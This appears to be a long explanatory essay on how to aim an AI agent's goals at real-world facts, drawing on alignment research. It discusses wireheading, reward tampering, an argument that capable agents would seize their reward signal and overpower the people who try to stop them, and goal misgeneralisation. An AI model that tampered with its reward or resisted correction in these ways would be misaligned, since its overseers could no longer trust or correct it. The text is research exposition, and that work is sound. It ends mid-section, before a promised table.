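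If the agent's model of the world has several levels of detail, the goal also has to apply at all of them. The same diamond may appear as a stone in a tray, as a crystal lattice and as a set of atomic nuclei, and the agent will fill in the finer levels only where it needs them. According to Arbital, nobody has worked out how to do probability theory on such models, even assuming unlimited computing power.

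Limited tasks have an advantage here. If a machine runs on known algorithms and doesn't rewrite itself, its representation may not change suddenly. According to Arbital, programmers might then be able to read the updates fast enough to keep the goal attached to the right part of the model. A robot that has to fill one cauldron by 1 pm could even work with a frozen model until then, as long as nothing happened in the kitchen that the model's format couldn't express.

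### Christiano's objection

In comments under Arbital's page, Christiano objected that the difficulty comes from hard-coding the concept. The approaches he took seriously define an agent's behaviour through what it perceives and let it learn what words refer to. Whatever process first taught the agent what "programmer" means could teach it again under a new physical theory. More likely, he thought, the agent's beliefs about the word would shift along with its beliefs about physics. He thought the diamond problem is, in a sense, so easy that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. Everyone already agreed that this was a dead end for realistic goals, and he thought it was nearly as obvious a dead end for diamond. He added that Bostrom had independently reached the same response.

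Human history supports his objection. People have kept talking about diamonds through the arrival of chemistry, the nucleus and quantum mechanics without needing a formula to rebind the word to each new theory. The objection also answers the AIXI-atomic example, which goes wrong only because the agent's builders fixed both the physics and the token for carbon. An agent with a wider range of hypotheses and a few hundred labelled stones could look for what the stones have in common, both before and after it discovered the nucleus.

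It might not find the same thing each time, however, because the simplest category depends on the model's language. Suppose all the labelled stones came from one mine and contained pairs of nitrogen atoms, as many natural diamonds do. In the old model, the shortest rule that covers them might be "carbon with four carbon neighbours". A new model might treat nitrogen pairs as a basic feature, which would make "crystals with nitrogen pairs" a shorter rule. That rule would fit every example but exclude pure diamond.

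A stronger reply is that an agent can know what a word means without being motivated by it. An agent has a reason to correct a mistaken belief about "diamond", because the mistake leads to bad predictions, but a utility function that reads an obsolete variable causes no bad predictions. The agent could understand exactly what its makers meant by "diamond" and still pursue whatever now occupies the old variable, as the kitchen robot does. Designers could tie the utility function to the learning process so that the two change together. The agent might then gain by influencing what it learns, and Arbital's list of research problems includes proving that an agent has no such motive. The goal would also no longer be fixed at the object level once and for all, because each change of model would require another round of learning.

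Asking people doesn't fully avoid the problem, since the agent must first locate the people. In Arbital's example, the agent's instructions say that programmers consist of carbon atoms, but the agent can find only quantum fields. This passage prompted Christiano's first comment, and he seems right on this narrow point. An agent that learned to recognise its programmers from experience would hardly stop recognising them because of a result in physics.

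Christiano accepted that getting agents to "actually care about stuff in the real world" is a real problem, but thought ontology identification was a strange way to describe it. He said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this theory began, fell back on a subtler justification when he pressed them, and that he knew of no public document explaining it.

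Arbital's own suggestions are closer to his position than the AIXI examples imply. One is a "transparent prior", which limits hypotheses to a language that engineers can inspect, such as networks of variables that cause one another over time. The engineers could then search the model for things made of six X, near six Y and six Z, that bind through shared X to four things of the same kind in a tetrahedron. This search would find diamond without anyone knowing the category's number, and the engineers could repeat it whenever the model changed. The approach fails if the network represents its surroundings only by simulating some other program, which brings back the trouble with AIXI-tl.

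### What an agent's behaviour reveals

Relearning and searching both assume that the agent has a world model and that something in it corresponds to diamond. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the first assumption. It shows that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently general agent and watch what it does can reconstruct how its environment works, without looking inside the agent.

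Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability p. An observer has the agent press either a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 20 times. The agent succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. If p is 0.35, a perfect agent presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards, so the observer estimates p as 7/20, or 0.35.

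For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps in sequence, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With a perfect agent and p = 0.5, goals of 51 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and lowering that bound to 0.01 takes goals of 5,001 steps. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because when p is 0.001, the bound at 51 steps is about 0.006, or six times p. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no world model.

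They tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theoretical bound useless. But as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of the world. But if the goals concern observations instead of the underlying states, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An agent that learned only to produce certain webcam readings might therefore have no model of cauldrons to recover.

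These theorems support the view that very capable agents contain knowledge of the world, but they don't show where diamond is represented in it. The observer states every goal in terms of a fixed list of states, such as "door open", which the agent already understands. The observer then recovers how those states lead to one another. Richens and colleagues point out that this is the true behaviour of the environment, not the agent's own representation of it. So an observer could find out how often the lever works and still not know where in the agent's network the door is represented.

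### When two models must share a concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns whether different minds end up with the same concepts. *Natural Abstraction*, a short reference entry, describes it as the hypothesis that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries.

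Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this must happen. Take two agents that make the same predictions about 1,000 rolls of a die. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of such numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a big, complicated neural network. Alice wants to be sure that her concept, the bias Λ, is present somewhere in Bob's model. Let X₁ be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the rest. Her concept must meet two conditions:

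mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that once Alice knows the bias, the first half of the rolls tells her nothing more about the second. Redundancy means that she can work out the bias from either half, with the remaining uncertainty, H, close to zero. A concept that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's hidden variables then determine it, provided they too account for everything that connects the two halves. This is because Bob's variables must capture anything the halves share, including the bias. They also prove that Alice has no such guarantee without redundancy, because Bob could use the first 500 rolls as his hidden variable.

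This bears on rebinding. De Blanc worried about an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but its new quantum model contains no clearly defined atoms. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples of a natural latent. Every sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the details of distant chunks are nearly independent. Any new theory that explains how the chunks are related should therefore still determine the temperature.

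The water level in a cauldron probably qualifies too, since it can be determined from either the left or right half. Using a threshold such as "90% full" loses a little precision. In a similar case, Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always give the same result unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about which side came up more often. Two agents that both track the water level should likewise agree on whether the cauldron is 90% full, except when the level is very close to that threshold.

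Not every simple physical fact has this protection. The position of a single nitrogen atom deep inside a crystal affects little beyond its immediate surroundings, so widely separated parts of the crystal carry no copies of it, and a coarser model could leave it out. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist. Their theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find out which of Bob's variables encode the bias.

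Researchers have sometimes found such variables in trained networks. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model that predicts images of a car on a hill. The model's internal vectors lie along a curve, where neighbouring points represent neighbouring positions of the car. When the researchers moved the vectors along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. They had located a simple physical fact, the car's position, in the network and edited it. But Richens and colleagues observe that, with such methods in general, a tool fitted to one network may need refitting when that network's weights change. The result therefore shows that people can locate a fact once, but leaves open the problem of rebinding after the weights change.

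Some evidence also suggests that models grow more alike as they improve. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports a few studies in which more powerful models had more similar internal representations than weaker ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, compares this to sharks and dolphins evolving similar shapes. It holds that the likeness is real but depends on similar pressures, and could break down under a different architecture or training method. *An Ontology of Representations* objects that the models converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, not on reality's own divisions. That would be good enough for the goal of filling a cauldron, but it is more worrying for a goal that must still apply after discoveries beyond current human science.

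### Building a readable model on purpose

Engineers could try to produce a world model that people can read from the start, instead of searching an existing network. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, argues that compression could produce such a model. People understand a body through organs and cells, or an economy through firms and markets, in steps small enough for working memory. Ruthenis takes this as evidence that the world has a layered structure. The shortest complete description of a large and varied body of data should follow that structure, because it would record only once any information that several parts share. If the compressor measures length in a language people know, such as Python, they should be able to read the result.

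The agenda also addresses ontology shifts. Python may be a poor language for describing the universe, in which case the compressor would do better to define a new language and write the model in that. But the definition also counts towards the total length. An opaque neural network would make a long definition, because the program would have to list every parameter separately. Ruthenis expects the shortest option to be a chain of short definitions, each building on earlier ones, which a person could follow from Python to the unfamiliar concepts. On this view, earlier symbolic AI failed because searching through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn, but another learning process might still produce a symbolic structure.

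Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first, learning an abstraction from many examples of its parts, has seen the most progress and is addressed by the natural latents research. The second, recognising a known abstraction in new material, has no formal theory yet. This is an everyday form of rebinding. A glider in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, moves across the grid, so it is made of different cells over time, and the cells in a person's eye respond to a different object whenever the person looks elsewhere. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for the third problem, cutting raw data into comparable samples automatically.

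The weakest step is the inference that a short description will be readable. Demski (2025) points out in *Condensation* that the shortest program for some data may be an incomprehensible mess rather than a beautiful scientific theory. The program in AIXI-tl that contains a civilisation of webcam forecasters is an extreme case. Ruthenis expects some mess and hopes practical adjustments will deal with it, but the argument gives no bound on how much there will be.

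Demski's essay presents an alternative by Sam Eisenstat, a theory of concepts that replaces compression with "condensation". The theory can be illustrated by an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise the text the clerk has to fetch. A single compressed volume would be a poor arrangement, because the clerk would need all of it for every question. It is better to put what two questions have in common into a shared notebook and keep the rest in separate ones. Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements close to the theoretical minimum must approximately correspond to each other.

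*A Summary of Condensation*, from March 2026, shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theorem. It also gives an example with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most sets of questions. A model with separate variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape scores much better, and those are the variables a person would choose.

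A good condensation would be attractive for an object-level goal because the answer to "Is the cauldron full?" would sit in a small, identifiable part of the model. *Condensation and Relevance*, a follow-up from January 2026, describes this as being able to answer typical questions at a glance. But Demski warns that good condensations don't exist for all data, and that the theory covers only the effort of fetching notebooks, not the computing the clerk must do to use them.

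## Aiming at the fact and not at signs of it

An agent whose world model represents diamonds may have no reason to make them. Engineers usually train agents on some sign of success, such as a sensor reading or a person's approval, and the agent may come to pursue the sign instead of the fact it is meant to indicate. Training can also leave the agent with a goal that matches neither.

### The apricot on the plate

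Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent whose job is to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a person rewards it by pressing a button whenever they see an apricot on the plate. The target fact is that the apricot is on the plate, and the camera image and the button press are only signs of it. As long as only a real apricot leads to a button press, an agent that learns to earn the reward also learns to put apricots on plates.

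A more capable agent could instead make a fake that fools the observer, press the button itself, or change what the computer records when someone presses it. None of these would achieve an environmental goal, which concerns the world outside the agent. But an agent whose goal is a simple function of its inputs has no reason to prefer the apricot.

Interfering with the measurement in this way is often called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which covers any exploitation of a flawed reward. If the observer rewards any small orange fruit and the agent brings a kumquat, the designers can fix the problem with a better rule. But a better rule won't help if the agent presses the button itself. The designers then need a system in which the agent doesn't control its own reward signal.

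Arbital uses the apricot example as a toy problem for researchers. Let E be 1 when there is an apricot on the plate, and let R be the reward. The designers first restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions in which R always equals E. Then they widen the range, and some of the new actions produce R = 1 while E = 0, with less effort than fetching an apricot. According to Arbital, an agent trained by ordinary methods would probably fetch apricots at first and then switch to the easier actions. A solution would be an agent that uses the new actions to get better at making E = 1. Adding a second sensor to detect tampering doesn't count as a solution, because a sufficiently capable agent could eventually interfere with that sensor too.

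### Why rewards can't separate the fact from the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent cannot learn from any amount of reward data that its designers meant the fact and not the signal. In their thought experiment, the designers have a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is never wrong, so measuring the target is not a problem. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

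Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number that reaches the camera. An agent that reasons by probability compares them like this:

new odds = old odds × P(rewards | camera) / P(rewards | box)

While nobody interferes with the camera, both explanations predict the same rewards, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the agent holds a sheet of paper with "1" written on it in front of the lens, the explanations predict different rewards, and the reward the agent receives will match what the camera records. So every test that separates the explanations favours the one based on the signal.

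The argument that a capable agent would run such a test, and then act on the result, has six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its surroundings work, so it will think of both.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning something new, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
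4. A test that separates the two explanations is cheap.
5. An agent with enough freedom of action can probably find some way to take over the signal, unless there is a theoretical reason why it can't.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat the people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

A small calculation shows how the premises about learning and cost work together. Suppose the agent has been earning 0.6 per step and gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1%. If the box explanation is true, testing wastes one step and costs 0.6. If the camera explanation is true, the agent earns an extra 0.4 in that step and in every later one. With n steps ahead of it, the expected gain from the test is

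0.01 × 0.4 × n − 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.004n − 0.594

This is positive when n is at least 149, so an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead will run the test and one that plans 100 steps ahead won't. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons, which researchers call myopia, as one possible remedy, though they have concerns about all the remedies they discuss. A short task gives some of the same protection, provided the agent has no use for reward after the task ends.

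The premise about bias depends on the agent's experience. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards needs a much longer description for "the memory cell that stores my score" than for "winning at chess", so it may never seriously consider the first. An agent that works in kitchens and laboratories must model cameras and computers anyway, so the extra description it needs is short. Designers could also try to invalidate the premise that a takeover is possible. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a room with its operator and giving it no interest in anything after the door opens, which might allow a proof that the agent can't gain by interfering outside the room.

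Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, object to an assumption that comes before all six premises, that an agent trained with rewards must be trying to get reward. They argue that a reward changes the agent's network, and that what the changed network pursues is a separate question. People can predict that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at an unfamiliar video game has to use its score to work out what counts as success. That seems right, but it shows only that a capable agent must be able to reason about where its rewards come from. It doesn't show that the agent would tamper with their source, and people who play a game for points don't usually tamper with the scoreboard.

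The interviewers in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to improve the world and ignore the number. Cohen replied that a line of text doesn't select actions, and that there is no clear way to write a program that turns the text into the behaviour it describes. Language-model agents now routinely follow written instructions, but they learned to do so through training, partly on rewards, so what they are pursuing when they comply remains an open question.

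### Judging plans by the present goal

A standard reinforcement learner rates plans by the reward it predicts it will receive. If it could rewire its reward button, it would rate that plan highly because it would predict high rewards afterwards. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes an agent that instead uses its *present* utility function to rate the futures it predicts. If that function assigns high utility to having apricots, the agent gives a low rating to a future with a rewired button and no apricots.

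Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this change does to an agent's incentives. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, Θₜ the reward function installed at that time, and k the moment at which the agent chooses its action. The two agents maximise

standard: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

present goal: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

with both sums over future times t. The second agent gains nothing directly from changing later reward functions, because they don't appear in its sum.

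Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. It gets corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also flip the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. The ideal version of each agent behaves as follows.

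| Agent | Behaviour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Makes both settings positive and collects rocks and diamonds | Tampers with its reward function |
| Uses its present goal and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Protects a mistaken goal |
| Uses its present goal and plans as if it will never change | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds | Doesn't prepare for corrections |
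| Tries to learn the user's intended goal | Visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds | Depends on the designers' model of how the user's behaviour reveals the goal |
| Uses the goal the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Gathers diamonds | May ignore a correction the user wouldn't have made in that case |

The agent that avoids the user shows a risk of giving a machine a simple physical goal. It fills the goal area with rocks while pursuing exactly the goal it has and doing nothing to corrupt that goal.

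These results also depend on assumptions that could fail in practice. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change its own goal to convince them that it would cooperate.

Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. An agent that judges futures by how they look will do this even if it never touches its reward function. Following the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, Everitt and colleagues remedy this by applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its images. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens does not believe a diamond is there. This works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs about diamonds correctly, and designers must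 reconnect it to those beliefs whenever the agent's way of representing them changes.

For years this idea had little practical testing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a training method and tried it on seven small simulated tasks. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains only one of them on the new experience. It then scores what each copy would do, using the original agent's current estimate of long-run reward. If the trained copy scores lower, the program discards the experience.

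In one task, a simulated robot arm is supposed to reach for a target, but holding still in a small region for 15 frames presses a hidden button worth 50 points. Ordinary learners exploited loopholes like this one. The new method reached about the same true performance as agents trained on the correct reward, averaged over ten runs per task. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the scores of both copies are within ε of their true values, the program rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.

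The grid tasks resemble Arbital's toy problem because the agents first train in versions where cheating is impossible and then enter versions where it is easy. In a task about moving a box, every run avoided cheating after 300 steps of this early training, but agents without it did no better than ordinary learners. The method can therefore only preserve a good goal that the agent already has. It also wouldn't catch a badly designed reward that the agent has already learned to value, such as points for collecting boosts in a boat race.

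The hardest test of aiming at the fact was a tomato-watering task in which stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the researchers supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the agent's reward model after early training did as well as training on the correct reward. The more elaborate check made a difference where the frozen model contained errors.

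### Learning the cause and not the label

Judging futures by the present goal helps only if that goal is already about the right thing. When designers can't write the goal down, they can try to teach it with labelled examples.

Demski considers an agent that learns what "building a bridge" means. If it learns to classify camera images, it can fool its own classifier by playing a video of bridge-building to the camera. Its trainers can add a television in front of the camera as a negative example, but they can't foresee every such trick. A better approach is for the agent to learn a world model first, purely by prediction, and then learn to classify situations in that model. The agent should then reject an unfamiliar trick because the plan contains no physical bridge.

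The category "situations that people labelled as building a bridge" still fits the examples at least as well as the intended category. Negative examples can't exclude it, because the trainers would have to label the same case both positive and negative.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* explains why the rival may even fit better. Someone puts objects on a pedestal, and an observer presses a button when she sees a strawberry. The causes run from the strawberry to her eyes, then to her judgement, her hand and the button. Suppose she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. No fact about strawberries explains that label, but a theory of what makes the button go down can include the banana peel. Causes closer to the button carry information about earlier causes and about the observer's mistakes.

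How much this matters depends on the amount of data and the number of mistakes. If the observer gets 3 labels in 1,000 wrong at random, an agent that explains the labels in terms of strawberries needs about 30 extra bits to record the errors. A theory of the observer can save at most those 30 bits, so it shortens the total description only if it adds fewer than 30 bits. With a million labels and the same error rate, the possible saving is about 29,500 bits. A small, clean set of examples can therefore favour the strawberry explanation, and goals that people can check with few mistakes have an advantage. The advantage shrinks if the agent already has a detailed model of people, because it can then refer to the observer's judgement in a few bits.

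Arbital suggests several ways to keep the agent aimed at the strawberry itself. A conservative agent would stay as close as possible to the positive examples, perhaps by buying the same brand from the same supermarket. Designers could forbid the learned category to depend on anything that happens after the strawberry reaches the pedestal, or limit the category's complexity once it works well. Arbital warns that a model of the observer could re-enter the category as what looks like a very complicated property of the fruit.

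The agent could also ask which category its trainers meant, but it would have to ask in words, because if it investigated by putting a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the observer would press the button and confirm the wrong answer. In Demski's version of this remedy, people classify imaginary cases, including bridges in worlds where nobody is there to label them. These cases distinguish the intended category from its rival, but people can judge them only if the agent can describe its concepts in terms they understand.

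### Asking the model what it knows

In a 2021 report, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu presented a related problem about a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences, and its owners watch the diamond through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and cover the lens with a screen that shows it still in place. An AI that can predict the video in detail may well represent the theft somewhere in its internal state, so the owners would like to train a "reporter" that reads that state and answers "Is the diamond still there?"

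People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters disagree only when the video is misleading and nobody can tell, so nobody can supply the correct label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training strategies and described how the reporter could still end up imitating a person under each one.

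They wanted a method that would work even in the worst imaginable case, and experiments on language models have been more encouraging. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. Simple linear classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could often recover the right answer when the name was Bob. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the two conditions on a standard accuracy score, and 75% of it on questions harder than those used to train the classifier. However, the researchers knew all the answers and had trained the models to make the errors. The same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four sets of text problems in which someone could have faked the measurements. Their detection methods beat simple baselines on most of them but fell short of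 the best possible performance.

### What goal does training install?

Yudkowsky argues that an exact loss function (the number that training reduces) for "an apricot on the plate" wouldn't be enough, even if designers could write one. Claim 16 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of difficulties on MIRI's website, is that training hard on an exact loss doesn't create an AI that represents that loss internally and keeps pursuing it in new circumstances. His evidence is evolution, which selected human ancestors for a single, simple quantity, the spread of their genes, but produced people who care about many other things and invented contraception.

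In claim 19, Yudkowsky writes that there is no known way to use losses, sensory inputs or rewards to direct a system at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its inputs. He accepts that a goal about things in the environment could arise by accident, since people do care about things outside their own heads, but he says nobody knows how to produce one on purpose.

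Claim 16 is in tension with the argument of Cohen and colleagues. If training on reward doesn't make reward the agent's goal, a capable agent may have no particular interest in the reward signal. The designers still wouldn't get an agent that wants apricots, but they would have to prevent a different failure.

Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison for training an AI. Evolution shaped people's reward circuits and their way of learning, and each person then acquired their own values through experience. One person's upbringing is a closer parallel, and there are billions of examples. Someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a future without them, and Pope doesn't expect more power to change that. Critics answer that people all start with similar reward circuits, which took evolution a very long time to find, and that engineers would have to find a suitable equivalent for machines.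 Pope replies that people born blind still develop ordinary human values despite lacking much of the usual input, so the process can't be very delicate.

Turner applied this view to diamonds in a 2022 essay. He proposed starting with a network that already knew a good deal about the world and rewarding it for approaching and collecting real diamonds in many settings. The rewards would only need to strengthen decisions the network made because it recognised a diamond, and to do so before the network understood its own training. They wouldn't need to define diamond perfectly. Once the network valued diamonds and understood how training could change it, it would have its own reason to protect that value. Turner was aiming for an agent that would reliably make diamonds, even if it also cared about other things.

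Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the young network would probably come to value something that merely correlated with diamonds in training. He also expected this value to change as the system grew more intelligent and reconciled its many competing impulses. Both sides were describing a system nobody had built, and the main evidence at the time came from much simpler agents.

In the best-known experiments, also from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates endless new levels. The agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters skilfully, but they usually ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training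 levels greatly reduced the problem.

CoinRun supports a modest form of claim 16. The reward was exact, but the agents learned a goal that matched it on the training levels and differed from it elsewhere. However, the training data gave them no reason to choose the coin over the end of the level, and a little variety in that data helped a great deal. Designers can add variety that separates the coin from the wall because they know the two might be confused. Separating a real apricot from everything that could ever fool an observer is much harder.

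### Finding a goal in a network and redirecting it

Yudkowsky's claim 17 is that there is no general way to put a particular inner property into a network or to verify that it is there. If engineers could find the part of a network that encodes its goal, they might be able to do both. John Wentworth proposed this in 2022 and called it "retargeting the search". He supposed that a capable network contains a general procedure for finding plans, which takes a target in the network's own internal language. Engineers would locate the target and replace it with the network's concept of, say, a diamond. They would then not have to instil the right goal through rewards, but they would still have to find the concept and be sure it was the right one.

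An experiment on a small network offers partial support. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied an agent that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always near the top right corner during training. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in these channels, they could often send the agent to a place they chose without retraining it. Their control was incomplete because the agent still tended to head for the top right, and no single part of the network contained the whole goal.

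In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found something closer to a plan in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Simple classifiers could detect from the agent's internal activity which way it planned to move and push boxes on squares it hadn't yet reached. When the researchers altered that activity, the agent tended to follow the altered plan. This changed its route but not its aim of getting boxes onto the marked squares.

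A more familiar way to change an agent's goal is to write a new one in a language model's instructions. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested how well language-model agents kept to a written goal when their surroundings pushed them towards competing ones. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added software support, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Newer models can work for much longer, so the figure is dated. The test also measured only what the agents did. An agent that wanted its user to believe a cauldron was full would behave just like one that wanted the cauldron to be full, until it had a chance to fool the user.

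## What makes a goal bounded

An agent may pursue exactly the outcome its designers intended and still never stop pursuing it. Limiting the goal's location, deadline and maximum score doesn't prevent this if the agent always picks the plan most likely to succeed, because it can nearly always make success slightly more likely. The limit has to be in the rule the agent uses to choose plans. Researchers have proposed several such rules, each with known gaps.

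### One more bucket

The broomstick in Arbital's example seems to have a bounded goal. Its utility is 1 if a cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise, so the goal concerns only one cauldron and only what happens before 1 pm. Arbital calls this a satisficing utility function, meaning that an outcome is either satisfactory or not and can't be better than satisfactory.

But an expected-utility maximiser with this function doesn't stop at a full cauldron. Since the only possible scores are 1 and 0, the expected utility of a plan is just its probability of success:

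E[U | π] = P(at least 90% full by 1 pm | π)

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Plan | Probability of success | Gain over the plan above |
|---|---|---|
| Pour until the cauldron looks full | 0.99 | |
| Also check the level with a stick | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Also install a second camera | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Also keep pouring until the workshop floods | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

After pouring, the broomstick may still be wrong about the water, because its camera could be faulty or an error could have corrupted its memory of what it did. Cromwell's rule holds that a reasoner should never give a claim about the world a probability of exactly 1, so there is always some doubt left to reduce. The gains in the table shrink tenfold each time but never reach zero, and the utility function has no penalty for effort. The maximiser therefore prefers the last plan, and would prefer an even more laborious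 one if it could think of one.

The vessel's location limits where the water must end up, but the broomstick can go anywhere to get cameras and buckets. The deadline lets the broomstick do as much as it can before 1 pm, which could be a great deal for a very capable machine. The top score would stop the broomstick only if it could be certain of having reached that score.

Designers could penalize effort. With a penalty of 0.001 for each additional measure, the broomstick would check with the stick but wouldn't install the camera. However, the designers would have to define effort, and the agent would have a reason to minimize its own effort, perhaps by getting something else to do the work.

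### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Arbital's remedy is a satisficing agent, which accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Every plan in the table meets this threshold, so the broomstick can pour until the cauldron looks full and then stop. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of success is no more acceptable than one with 0.99, so the agent has no reason to prefer a more laborious plan that is slightly more likely to succeed. The threshold has to apply to plans because the agent chooses plans and can never be sure of their outcomes. No reward function can express such a threshold, so designers would have to build it into the part of the agent that selects plans.

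The threshold would also have to be below what ordinary effort can achieve. A broomstick that fills the cauldron each day with 95% probability will fail on about 18 days a year. If its owner decides that is too many and raises the threshold to 0.99999, flooding the workshop becomes the only acceptable plan in the table.

Even at 0.95, the rule allows flooding. The agent's choice then depends on the order in which it considers plans. An agent that tries short, low-effort plans first will probably settle on the bucket. But an agent whose planner happens to produce the most reliable plan first will accept it and behave exactly like a maximiser. The rule also allows the broomstick to destroy the world at 1:01 pm, unless designers add penalties for side effects.

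A threshold on the main goal isn't enough if some other part of the agent has no limit. Arbital's example is a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". The broomstick might also have a perception module that tries to estimate the water level as accurately as it can. One bucket would meet the main planner's goal, but the perception module would still try to add the second camera, and then a third. So designers have to give every subprocess its own stopping point.

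An AI with a bounded goal can still be autonomous. A commenter on Arbital's page finds the term "task AI" confusing because people take it to mean an AI without autonomy, whereas Arbital means a satisficing agent that may act quite independently.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way of choosing among good plans that makes strange ones unlikely. She presented it at a workshop in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer works as follows:

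1. Start with a base distribution γ, which gives every available action a probability. This could be how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions, up to a total probability of q under γ.
4. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to γ.

With q = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the top 10% of what a person might do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. The same factor therefore limits any harm c(a) that the designers forgot to include in the utility function, as long as c(a) is never negative:

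E[c | quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c | γ]

The designers don't need to know what c is. They need only believe that the base distribution does little harm on average.

Suppose that a person asked to fill the cauldron forgets with probability 0.3, pours until it looks full with probability 0.6, and also checks with a stick with probability 0.0999. One time in 10,000, they flood the workshop and cause £10,000 of damage. With the success rates from the earlier table, different values of q give these results:

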